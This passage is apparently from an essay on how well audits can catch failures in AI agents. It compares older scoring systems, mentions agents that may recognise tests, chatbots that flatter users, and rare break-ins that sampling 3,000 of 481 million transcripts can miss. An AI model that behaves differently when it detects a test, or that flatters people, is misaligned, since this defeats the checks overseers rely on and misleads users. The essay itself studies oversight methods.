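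The opposing view is that the older cases encourage too much confidence in audits. The older systems produced fixed scores for a narrow purpose, and their errors affected so many people that a modest sample would have revealed them. Auditors of AI agents may be looking for a few severe failures among hundreds of millions of transcripts, in a system that may recognise their tests. The older cases may also lead auditors to look for the wrong kind of error. Hägele's team found that models' failures became less consistent on long tasks, so repeated attempts may reveal a danger that a careful check of a single answer would miss.

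The first view is more convincing for common faults in everyday use. A few hundred paired questions could show whether a chatbot flatters people, and the chatbot would be less likely to detect the test if the questions came from real conversations. The second view is more convincing for rare, severe failures. If reviewers read 3,000 random transcripts of AI agents and find no break-ins, they can rule out a rate above about one in 1,000. Among 481 million transcripts, that would still allow about 481,000 break-ins.
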